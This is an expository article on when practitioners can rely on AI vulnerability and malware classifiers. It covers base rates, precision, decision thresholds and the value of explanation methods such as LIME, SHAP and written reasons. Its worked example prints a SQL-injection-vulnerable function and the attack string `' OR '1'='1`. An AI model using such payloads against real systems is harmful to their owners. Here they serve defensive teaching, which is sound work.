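# When to Rely on an AI Security Tool's Prediction: Trust Calibration and the Role of Explanations

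## What a security classifier tells a practitioner, and what it leaves open

A security classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a function in source code, a file or a network event, to a class such as "vulnerable" or "benign". Software companies use classifiers to search code for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, and security teams use them to detect malware and signs of intrusion. When a classifier flags an input, it alerts a practitioner, either the developer who owns the code or the security analyst on duty. Some alerts are wrong, so the practitioner has to decide how much to rely on each one. Many tools attach an explanation to help with that decision, such as a highlighted line or a paragraph of reasons. Explanations are one proposed way to improve trust calibration, the match between a person's trust in a tool and what the tool can do.

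The number of these decisions is growing. Public disclosures of vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, according to *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in security research) by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026).

### One alert, from function to screen

The following Python function looks up a customer in a database.

```python
1  def find_customer(db, name):
2      name = name.strip()
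3      query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
4      log.info("customer lookup")
5      return db.execute(query)
```

Line 3 builds a database command by pasting the caller's text into it, a flaw called SQL injection. If the caller enters `Ann`, the command finds Ann. But if the caller enters `' OR '1'='1`, the command selects every row where the name is empty or 1 equals 1, so the database returns the whole customer list. The usual fix is to send the name to the database separately from the command.

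DeepVulGuard, an experimental extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, shows how such a function leads to an alert. Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Closing the Gap* how they built it at Microsoft. When the developer asks for a scan, CodeBERT, a language model for source code that the researchers trained further for this task, predicts whether the snippet contains a vulnerability, which tokens (words and symbols) cause it, and which of 27 types it belongs to. The tool then inserts a comment at the suspect line and sends the snippet to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, asking whether an SQL injection is present there. The developer sees an alert only if the answer is yes. In that case, the editor highlights the line, adds an entry with a confidence score to its list of problems, and shows GPT-4's reasons in a chat panel.

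The developer can now accept the prediction and change the code, gather more evidence first, or close the alert and leave the code alone. Gathering evidence could mean tracing where `name` comes from or running the function with hostile input. Here the answer depends on the function's callers, because nobody can inject anything if every caller passes a name from a fixed list. This kind of dependence on outside code is common. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Risse and colleagues, who found that most of the functions they examined could not be judged without more context.

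Practitioners may dismiss an alert even when they think it is correct. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* gives the examples of an error in code used only for testing and one that is not worth fixing. In August 2026, GitHub added the reason "Mitigated" for a vulnerability that remains in the code while an outside control, such as a firewall, reduces the risk (*Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason*, 2026). Counting every dismissal as a false alarm therefore overstates how often a tool was wrong. A dismissal on GitHub also applies to every branch of the project, and the same code raises no alert at the next scan, so a mistaken dismissal can hide a real flaw until somebody reopens the alert.

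### Rules, trained classifiers and agents

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The practitioners distinguished rule-based tools, which use explicit patterns written by experts, from machine-learning tools, which derive their patterns from data.

Rule-based static analysers examine code without running it. One example is CodeQL, which produces many GitHub alerts. A rule for SQL injection might report any outside text that reaches a database command without first passing through a function known to make it safe. Anyone who can read the rule can work out why the alert appeared, and the same rule gives the same result on the same code. A rule fails in cases it doesn't cover, so code that cleans its input with a library missing from CodeQL's rules can still set off an alert. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026),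 static analysers miss many real bugs, and their false alarms are a main reason developers ignore or abandon them.

A function-level classifier learns from thousands of functions labeled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". For a new function, it computes a vulnerability probability between 0 and 1, and the tool raises an alert if that probability exceeds a threshold. Training does not guarantee that the pattern the classifier learns is related to the flaw. In PrimeVul, a widely used collection of C and C++ functions, longer functions are more often vulnerable, and Bian and colleagues found that ranking functions by length alone worked about as well as a trained CodeBERT on a standard measure. They also tested CodeBERT on a function that reads ZIP files in the operating system SerenityOS. It gave the flawed version a probability below the threshold and the longer, repaired version a probability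 above it. When the researchers padded the flawed version to the same length with wordless comments, its probability also rose above the threshold.

The absence of an alert can be just as hard to interpret. CodeBERT and similar models process only the first 510 tokens of a function. For vulnerable functions longer than 4,000 tokens in the PrimeVul training set, 79% of the repairs lie entirely beyond those first 510 tokens, in code the model never processes.

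By 2026 companies also offered agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a security review across many files. OpenAI's *FAQ* on Codex Security says that its agent writes a threat model (a summary of the project's entry points and of what it trusts), reviews code changes for likely flaws, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated container, and proposes a patch. If the reproduction fails, the finding stays on the list as unvalidated. According to AWS's *Review findings from a code review*, each finding from the AWS agent includes a description, severity rating, code locations, risk reasoning and suggested fixes. Agents' findings are also alerts, since each is a positive verdict on a piece of code, but they contain far more text than a classifier's label. They are also less repeatable than a rule's output. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* warns that two scans of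 the same code can return different results because the agent adapts its analysis to each run.

The three approaches often work together. Steenhoek and colleagues trained DeepVulGuard's classifier on more than 1.3 million alerts labelled by CodeQL, a rule-based tool, so the training data included CodeQL's errors. Other pipelines use a language model to sort a static analyser's warnings, and OpenAI presents Codex Security as a complement to rule-based scanners.

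### Why most alerts can be wrong when most predictions are right

Suppose a tool scans 10,000 functions, of which 1% (the base rate) are vulnerable. The tool flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Vulnerable (100) | Not vulnerable (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 true positives | 495 false positives |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

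The tool raises 585 alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it flags, is 90%. Its accuracy, the share of all functions that it classifies correctly, is about 95%. Precision is low because only 100 functions are vulnerable and 9,900 are not, so wrongly flagging 5% of the larger group produces 495 false alerts, far more than the 90 correct ones. A program that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate on the same functions.

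Precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless functions that the tool flags). Axelsson applied this formula to security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but people tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, which is the fallacy of the title. He then imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of only 66%.

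Precision therefore depends on both the tool and the code it scans. PrimeVul has roughly one vulnerable function for every 32 harmless ones, according to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). At that base rate, the imaginary tool's precision would be 36%. Bian and colleagues grouped PrimeVul's training functions by length and found that 0.27% of the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. If the tool's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same across lengths, about 5% of its alerts on the shortest functions would be correct, and about 65% on the longest. A developer who learned to trust its alerts on long functions would trust them far too much on short ones.

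Published results can obscure a detector's low precision. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, constructed a dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100 and plotted a detector's recall against its false-positive rate. The curve looked excellent, but the precision was too low for many security uses. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise found precision and recall more informative than accuracy for function-level classifiers.

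*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real case in which the more dangerous tool had the higher accuracy. Two static analysers had produced 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 160 of them false alarms. When language models alone decided which warnings to discard, they missed between 11 and 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs. A more cautious system, which discarded a warning only after program analysis had ruled out the error, missed none, but it kept more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points lower.

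Researchers often combine precision and recall in F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. The imaginary tool has an F1 of about 26%, which would rise to about 51% at PrimeVul's base rate. Real function-level classifiers have scored lower on PrimeVul. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reports that the best models reached an F1 of only around 20%, with no statistically significant advantage over a simple classifier that used basic code measurements. DeepVulGuard did better on a different benchmark, with 80% precision and 32% recall, meaning that most of its alerts were correct but it missed about two thirds of the flaws.

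The best agents of 2026 have much higher precision on real software. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. By contrast, only about 5% of the reports that the curl project received in 2025 proved valid. None of these figures measures recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities an agent missed in real software. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate agents by the share of delivered results that prove valid. Practitioners have the same problem, since a tool doesn't show them the vulnerabilities it misses.

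Even an exact precision figure would not show whether a particular alert is real. A practitioner knowing that 90 of the 585 alerts are real would still have to find out which 90.

### Four kinds of explanation

Tools offer four main kinds of help with that sorting. For the customer lookup they could look like this:

| Explanation | What the developer might see |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | Line 3 in colour, with the strongest shade on `+ name +` |
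| Confidence score | "Vulnerable: 0.93" |
| Similar past cases | Three older functions in which developers repaired an SQL injection |
| Written reasons | "The value of `name` enters the query unchanged, so a user who controls it can alter the command." |

Highlighting methods score each input feature (here, each token) by its influence on the prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, typically by deleting words, and records how the classifier's confidence changes. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and highlights the words with the largest coefficients. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) credits LIME to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin.

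SHAP also alters the input and observes the output, but it uses a method from game theory to divide credit for the result among the features. Each feature's score is an estimate of its Shapley value, its average contribution over the possible combinations of the other features. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) describes SHAP as slower but more robust than LIME.

Classifiers such as CodeBERT compute attention weights internally. For every pair of tokens, a weight determines how much the model draws on one when processing the other. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) add up these weights for each token, then add up the token totals on each line and mark the lines with the highest totals.

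All three methods estimate what influenced the prediction, not where the flaw is. Pintore and colleagues show a real function that CodeBERT correctly classified as vulnerable. The flaw was on line 4, but the most influential lines were 3 and 5. A developer who studied only those two lines could have dismissed a correct alert.

A confidence score needs no extra method to produce, because it is usually the number that the classifier compared with its threshold. A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the function is vulnerable only if about 93 in every 100 functions with that score are vulnerable, a property known as model calibration. Confidence also differs from severity, which is how much damage a flaw would do if it were real. Anthropic's *Claude Security* product page mentions ratings for both, but the list of fields on the company's help page in December 2026 includes only a severity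 rating.

A tool can find similar past cases by representing each function as a list of numbers and retrieving the earlier functions whose numbers are closest. The functions may be similar because of the flaw, but they may equally be similar because of their length, their naming style or the fact that both access a database.

The language model that writes an explanation may not be the model that made the prediction. In DeepVulGuard, CodeBERT flags the code and GPT-4 writes the explanation. GPT-4 receives the code, the type of alert and the suspect line, but no information about how CodeBERT reached its prediction. Its explanation is therefore a separate assessment of the code, and could correctly describe a SQL injection even if CodeBERT had flagged the function because of its length.

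Agents can add evidence that does not depend on an explanation of the model's reasoning. When Codex Security tests a suspected flaw, it attaches the results of the commands it ran, including error output and test results. A reproducer is an input or test that anyone can run to see the flaw occur. For the customer lookup, it would be a call to the function with the text `' OR '1'='1`, and the developer would see the function return the whole customer list.

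## When relying on a prediction is right, and how explanations are supposed to help

The terms for how people depend on AI tools come from older research on automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two failures. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead an operator to stop monitoring a machine or to let it bias a decision. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that could have helped. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms off against missed events. The imaginary scanner with a precision of 15% could easily have this effect, since about five in six of its alerts would be false.

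### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews cases where people relied on automation too much and cases where they relied on it too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

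Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a tool will help a person reach a goal in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, which for a security alert means accepting or rejecting the classifier's prediction. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool also matter. A developer with a release due in an hour may accept an alert from a scanner they distrust, because changing the flagged line is quicker than disputing the alert.

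Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Over-reliance on a security classifier includes rewriting harmless code after a false alarm and leaving a vulnerable function alone because the tool raised no alert.

Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds the tool's abilities, which Lee and See call overtrust, or falls short of them, which they call distrust. They also describe the resolution of trust, which is how well it tracks differences in ability, and its specificity, which is how far it attaches to a particular function of the tool or a particular moment rather than to the tool as a whole. The imaginary scanner's alerts are correct far more often on long functions than on short ones, so a developer who trusts them all equally has poor resolution, even if their trust is right on average. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate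 trust not greater trust."

Trust can also match a tool's abilities by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. The model may well be trustworthy, since a company that can afford a polished interface can often afford a good model, but the user would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when the tool's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring a person's trust, making the tool better or worse, and measuring again. If the trust stays the same, it was unwarranted.

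They also insist on stating what the person trusts the tool to do, and they call this a contract. A developer could reasonably trust a scanner to find every database command built from pasted text, but not to determine whether an attacker can reach each one.

Most researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the predictions that are right and rejects the ones that are wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this standard until the truth is known. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the AI acts sensibly, but the usual definition counts the decision as over-reliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the person accepts advice from an AI they can expect to outperform them.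 The usual definition still works in experiments, where the researchers know the answers and can count each kind of error, but a practitioner looking at an alert needs a rule that uses only what they know at the time.

### A rule for dismissing, acting or checking

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, given everything the practitioner knows so far. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a real flaw in place (less the cost of repairing it), *W* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *c* the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The practitioner has three options, with these average costs:

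- Dismissing the alert costs *pL*, because the loss occurs only if the flaw is real.
- Acting without a check costs (1 − *p*)*W*, because the work is wasted only if the alarm is false.
- Checking first costs *c* either way.

Checking has a lower expected loss than dismissing when *p* is above *c*/*L*, and a lower expected loss than acting when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*W*. The practitioner should check when *p* is between those two values, dismiss the alert when *p* is below them, and act at once when *p* is above them.

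Suppose a check takes one hour, a missed flaw does harm equivalent to losing 200 hours, and acting on a false alarm wastes 10. Checking is then the best option when the probability that an alert is real lies between 0.005 and 0.9. For an alert with a 30% chance of being real, dismissing it loses 60 hours on average, acting on it unchecked wastes 7, and checking it takes 1. The range shrinks as checks take longer. At these values of *L* and *W*, it vanishes when a check takes about nine and a half hours. From that point on, the practitioner should act on any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being real and dismiss the rest.

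Medicine has long used a rule of this form. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test if it is between them, then base the decision on the result.

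The rule assumes that the practitioner knows the options and can quantify the downsides of each. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) criticises research on trust calibration for making such assumptions too freely. It describes a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is right. The hiker follows it, finds no trees there for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool was sound, but shelter and safe footing mattered as well as the length of the path. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked somebody with more experience.

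Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is a useful goal for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. They object to it as a general goal because in large-world problems people do not know all the outcomes and may still be working out what they want. They argue that frameworks that assume known costs work only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

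Alerts raise both kinds of problem. Whether an attacker can inject a command through a particular function is a small-world question that a check can answer. Whether a team should keep repairing such functions one by one or replace its whole database layer is a larger question, which better-calibrated trust in the scanner will not settle. The objection about unknown losses is weaker for a single alert, because rough estimates are often enough. If a check takes an hour and the alert has a 30% chance of being real, checking is the best option when missing a real flaw would lose the team more than about 3.3 hours and acting on a false alarm would waste more than about 1.4 hours.

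### What an explanation can change

An explanation could help with this decision by changing *p* or lowering *c*. People mostly hope that explanations will change *p*, by making the practitioner more confident in an alert when the reason given is good and less confident when it is bad.

Suppose that the explanation looks good for 90% of real alerts and for only 10% of false ones. Out of 100 alerts with a 30% chance of being real, 30 are real, and 27 of those have good-looking explanations. Of the 70 false alarms, 7 have good-looking explanations. So 27 of the 34 alerts that look good are real, or 79%. Of the 66 that look bad, 3 are real, or about 4.5%. The average cost of each option, in hours, is then:

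| | Chance of being real | Dismiss | Act unchecked | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the explanation | 0.30 | 60 | 7 | 1 |
| Explanation looks good | 0.79 | 159 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Explanation looks bad | 0.045 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 1 |

Checking is the best choice in every row. The explanation separates real alerts from false ones quite well, but the developer spends time reading it and then checks whether the explanation looks good or bad. To justify acting without a check, good-looking explanations would have to be 21 times as common among real alerts as among false ones, but in the example they are only 9 times as common. To justify dismissing an alert without a check, bad-looking explanations would have to be about 85 times as common among false alerts as among real ones.

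Doctors face the same situation. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that even a negative test would leave the probability above the level at which doctors treat. The test gives information about the disease, but there is no reason to order it because the doctor would treat the patient whatever the result.

An explanation that does not change *p* can still be valuable if it makes the check quicker. If it identifies the line, the input that reaches it and the missing safeguard, the developer may need ten minutes instead of an hour. At that rate, checking all 585 alerts from the imaginary scanner would take about 98 hours instead of 585.

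A team without enough time to check every alert could also benefit from the change in *p*. With these figures, checking an alert with a good-looking explanation saves only about an hour compared with acting on it straight away, while checking one with a bad-looking explanation saves about eight hours compared with the next best option. The team should therefore act on the alerts with good-looking explanations and save its checks for the doubtful ones, where acting without a check carries a 4.5% chance of losing 200 hours.

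There is also a general reason to expect more from lowering *c*. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves a person's decisions. They prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can rearrange or summarise the information in the code but cannot add to it, and an ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion the code supports. The developer in the example learned something from the explanation only because they had not yet studied the code closely. The proof does not cover an explanation that draws on something the developer has not seen, such as another file.

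Real people are not ideal reasoners, so explanations can still help them despite the proof, but only by making information easier to extract or use. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy after seeing a chest X-ray and a model's prediction. They compared LIME, SHAP and two explanations that each show a similar past case, one with the same predicted label and one with a different label. On their own, the past cases carried more information about the right decision than LIME or SHAP did. All four carried far less than the patient's own data, so a doctor would still have to study that data to make the best possible decision.

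### The argument for explanations

The usual argument for showing explanations to practitioners has a different route in mind. It can be set out in four premises:

1. The explanation reports what the classifier used to make its prediction.
2. Good reasons go with correct predictions, and bad reasons with wrong ones.
3. The practitioner can tell good reasons from bad ones with less effort than a full check would take.
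4. The practitioner then relies more on predictions with good reasons and less on those with bad ones.

If all four hold, explanations make reliance more appropriate. Jacovi and colleagues give a similar account of intrinsic trust, their term for trust that comes from seeing how a model reasons. It arises only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and finds it matches their own idea of sound reasoning. They contrast it with extrinsic trust, which comes from a track record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

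The best-known illustration of the argument is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who devised LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

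The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction, and answered the same questions again.

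| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the premises seem to hold here. LIME marked the snow, which the classifier did use. Snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. The students could see this at a glance, and most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it.

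But the researchers asked about the classifier as a whole, while a practitioner usually has to decide about one alert. All ten predictions depended on the presence or absence of snow, and eight were correct. A student who rejected every prediction made for a bad reason would have rejected eight correct predictions to avoid two wrong ones. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations would have reduced trust in a good model too. It also had no group of students who looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look.

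Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* compares a better and a worse classifier, both of which sort texts about religion into "Christianity" or "atheism". The worse one scored higher on the standard test, 94.0% to 88.6%, because it had learned from names and message headers that happened to go with one class. On web pages collected separately, it scored 57.3% and the better one scored 69.0%. People recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations from both. This again supports using explanations to choose a tool.

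For single predictions, the researchers used simulated users. They randomly labelled a quarter of the words in product reviews "untrustworthy", and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated users did best with LIME's explanations. But they were programmed to always recognise a bad reason and act on it, so the experiment assumed the third and fourth premises. It also judged whether a prediction was trustworthy by the words behind it, regardless of whether the prediction was correct, so it could not measure how often good reasons and correct answers occur together.

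### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dispute the first premise. Methods such as LIME explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one. They argue that if the second model matched the first completely, people could understand the first directly and would not need an explanation. If the match is incomplete, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test the model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

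The dilemma is too strict for a practitioner who wants an account of one prediction. LIME's simple model only has to match the classifier for inputs close to that one, and a partial match may be enough to show that a prediction depends on snow. Researchers can also measure faithfulness when they know which features a classifier uses. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the method can work, but these classifiers were simple enough to read directly. Researchers have no such list of the features used by a large model such as CodeBERT, so the worry about unknown faithfulness remains.

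Fok and Weld reply, more radically, that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. A listener can use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how they reached it. DeepVulGuard's written explanations could help in the same way. GPT-4 has no information about why CodeBERT flagged a function, but if its explanation correctly identifies a line where a customer's name enters a database command unchanged, the developer can check that line.

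This defense of the explanation drops the premise that the developer is judging the classifier's reasons, and has the developer judge only the evidence for the flaw. Faithfulness would still matter to a team deciding whether to buy the scanner, because an unfaithful explanation could hide that the scanner relies on irrelevant features of the code, as an image classifier might rely on snow in the background.

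### Good reasons for wrong answers

According to Fok and Weld, the second premise fails in two ways. One is that a classifier can be wrong for a plausible reason. In one of their examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme before concluding that the film was terrible. A classifier labels the review positive and highlights the praise, which is a sensible reason for the prediction even though the prediction is wrong.

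A classifier can also be right for a bad reason, as with the wolves in the snow. A person who rejects its answer because the reason is bad makes a mistake. A more careful person will realise that the answer might still be right, but has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation saves them no time.

Both failures could occur with the customer lookup from the previous section. If every caller takes the name from a fixed list, an alert that highlights the pasted name is a false alarm, even though it gives a good reason for suspicion. The alert would be right but its reason worthless if callers accept names from strangers and the classifier flagged the function only because it was long.

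The premise does not require a perfect connection between reasons and answers. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does better on some kinds of case, users can trust it on those cases only. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be reliable for one part of the population. Fok and Weld also allow that some reasons are bad enough on their own to justify doubting a prediction. If a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be worried.

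So the premise needs only a statistical connection, but the decision rule shows how strong that connection must be to change what a practitioner does. In the worked example, explanations looked good nine times as often for real alerts as for false ones, which would be impressive, but this was still not enough to replace a one-hour check. With the same explanations, acting on an alert unchecked because its explanation looked good would make sense if a false alarm wasted less than about five hours. Dismissing one unchecked because its explanation looked bad would make sense if a missed flaw meant losing less than 22 hours, though few teams would put the loss from an exploitable flaw that low.

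### Judging a reason without redoing the work

Anyone can recognise snow in a photo without training, but recognising a bad reason for calling a C function vulnerable may take the same knowledge, and reading nearly the same code, as deciding whether the function is vulnerable. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a field gains no intrinsic trust from an explanation, however simple the model is.

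Fok and Weld build their main argument on this difficulty. They claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Their standard for improvement is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is an AI that predicts whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can trust the answer blindly or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. They can then accept the answers that pass and spend time only on the mazes where the AI failed. Together, the person and the AI can do better than either would alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person. In many computer science problems, finding a solution may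 likewise take an enormous search, while checking a proposed one is fast.

Small changes to the task can remove the benefit. Fok and Weld predict that if the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the path to one of them will not help much, because the person still has to find the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to all three should help. Even in the original maze, a valid path proves that a solution exists, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, an input that makes a program fail shows that the flaw reported by a security alert is real, but if an input does nothing, the flaw may still exist and need a different input to trigger it.

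To support the claim, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the human-AI team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both even though the explanation did not allow verification. But it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

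This pattern is striking, but weaker than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published. None of the tasks involved finding flaws in code; the closest was fraud detection. Fok and Weld also concede that the theory may seem self-evident, but reply that most researchers have instead focused on showing people how the model reached its prediction.

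The theory does not rule out any one type of explanation. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, while highlighted phrases in a film review do not verify that the reviewer liked the film. The usefulness of highlighted code should also depend on what needs checking. When a line inserts outside text into a database command, a developer who knows the flaw can recognise the danger from that line. If the danger depends on who calls the function, highlighting the line saves some searching, but the developer still has to do most of the check. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, and they expect that even a maze with 90% of its path drawn would be easier to check. An explanation of an alert could likewise be useful if it cut an hour's check to half an hour.

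### Whether people act on what they read

Even a person who could tell good reasons from bad may not try. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust in a recommendation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People who see an explanation before forming their own view can also become anchored to it. Lee and See describe an older aviation case in which pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. If explanations work like this, they make people more likely to accept wrong predictions as well as right ones.

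Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance comes from people weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right, rather than from a fixed weakness of human thinking. Many earlier experiments used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. In one, people read a passage and answered a question, with an explanation that was about as demanding as the passage. Someone in that position could reasonably skip the explanation and either trust the AI or do the task alone.

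They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, where following a drawn path saved much more work, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, as did higher pay for correct answers. These results contradict the claim that explanations can never reduce over-reliance. They also fit Fok and Weld's theory, because a path drawn through a maze is unusually easy to check.

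They also fit the decision rule, with one complication. The rule includes the whole loss from a missed flaw, while Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people responding to what they themselves stand to lose or gain. If a manager counts closed alerts, time spent checking lowers an analyst's count, and the analyst may never hear about a flaw that got through. Dismissing an alert unchecked can then be better for the analyst even when it is bad for the company.

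## Tests of highlighted lines and features

Researchers can test two parts of the argument for explanations without involving practitioners. They can alter the input and rerun the classifier to see whether a highlight marks what the classifier used. They can also compare highlights with code whose flaws are known to see whether good reasons go with correct predictions. Most of these tests use function-level vulnerability detectors or malware detectors, and they measure faithfulness, stability or localisation.

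### How to measure a highlight

Suppose a classifier gives the customer lookup a vulnerability score of 0.93, and an explanation marks `+ name +` on line 3. A test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Blank out the marked tokens, for example by replacing them with zeros in the classifier's input.
2. Run the classifier on the altered function.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

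If removing the tokens that the explanation marked lowers the classifier's score to 0.20, and removing random tokens lowers it only to 0.90, the classifier relied heavily on the marked tokens. The usual measure, fidelity, is the average of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) over many functions, where *f* is the classifier's score, *x* the original function and *x*′ the altered one. Some researchers instead count how often the predicted class changes.

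Stability is the agreement between explanations of the same prediction. If two runs each pick out ten tokens and share four, their overlap is 0.4. A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an edge detector, which marks the same outlines in a picture every time, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

Localisation is how well the marked lines match the flawed ones. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU):

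IoU = |*E* ∩ *G*| / |*E* ∪ *G*|

Here *E* is the set of marked lines and *G* the set of flawed lines, so IoU is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either. If only line 3 of the customer lookup counts as flawed, the scores are:

| Marked lines | In both sets | In either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1, 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

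The result depends on which lines count as flawed. Datasets of real vulnerabilities usually count the lines that the patch changed. The usual patch for the customer lookup changes line 3, which builds the command, and line 5, which must now send the name separately. If both lines count, an explanation that marks only line 3 scores 0.5, even though a developer needs only line 3 to see the problem.

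### Different methods, different highlights

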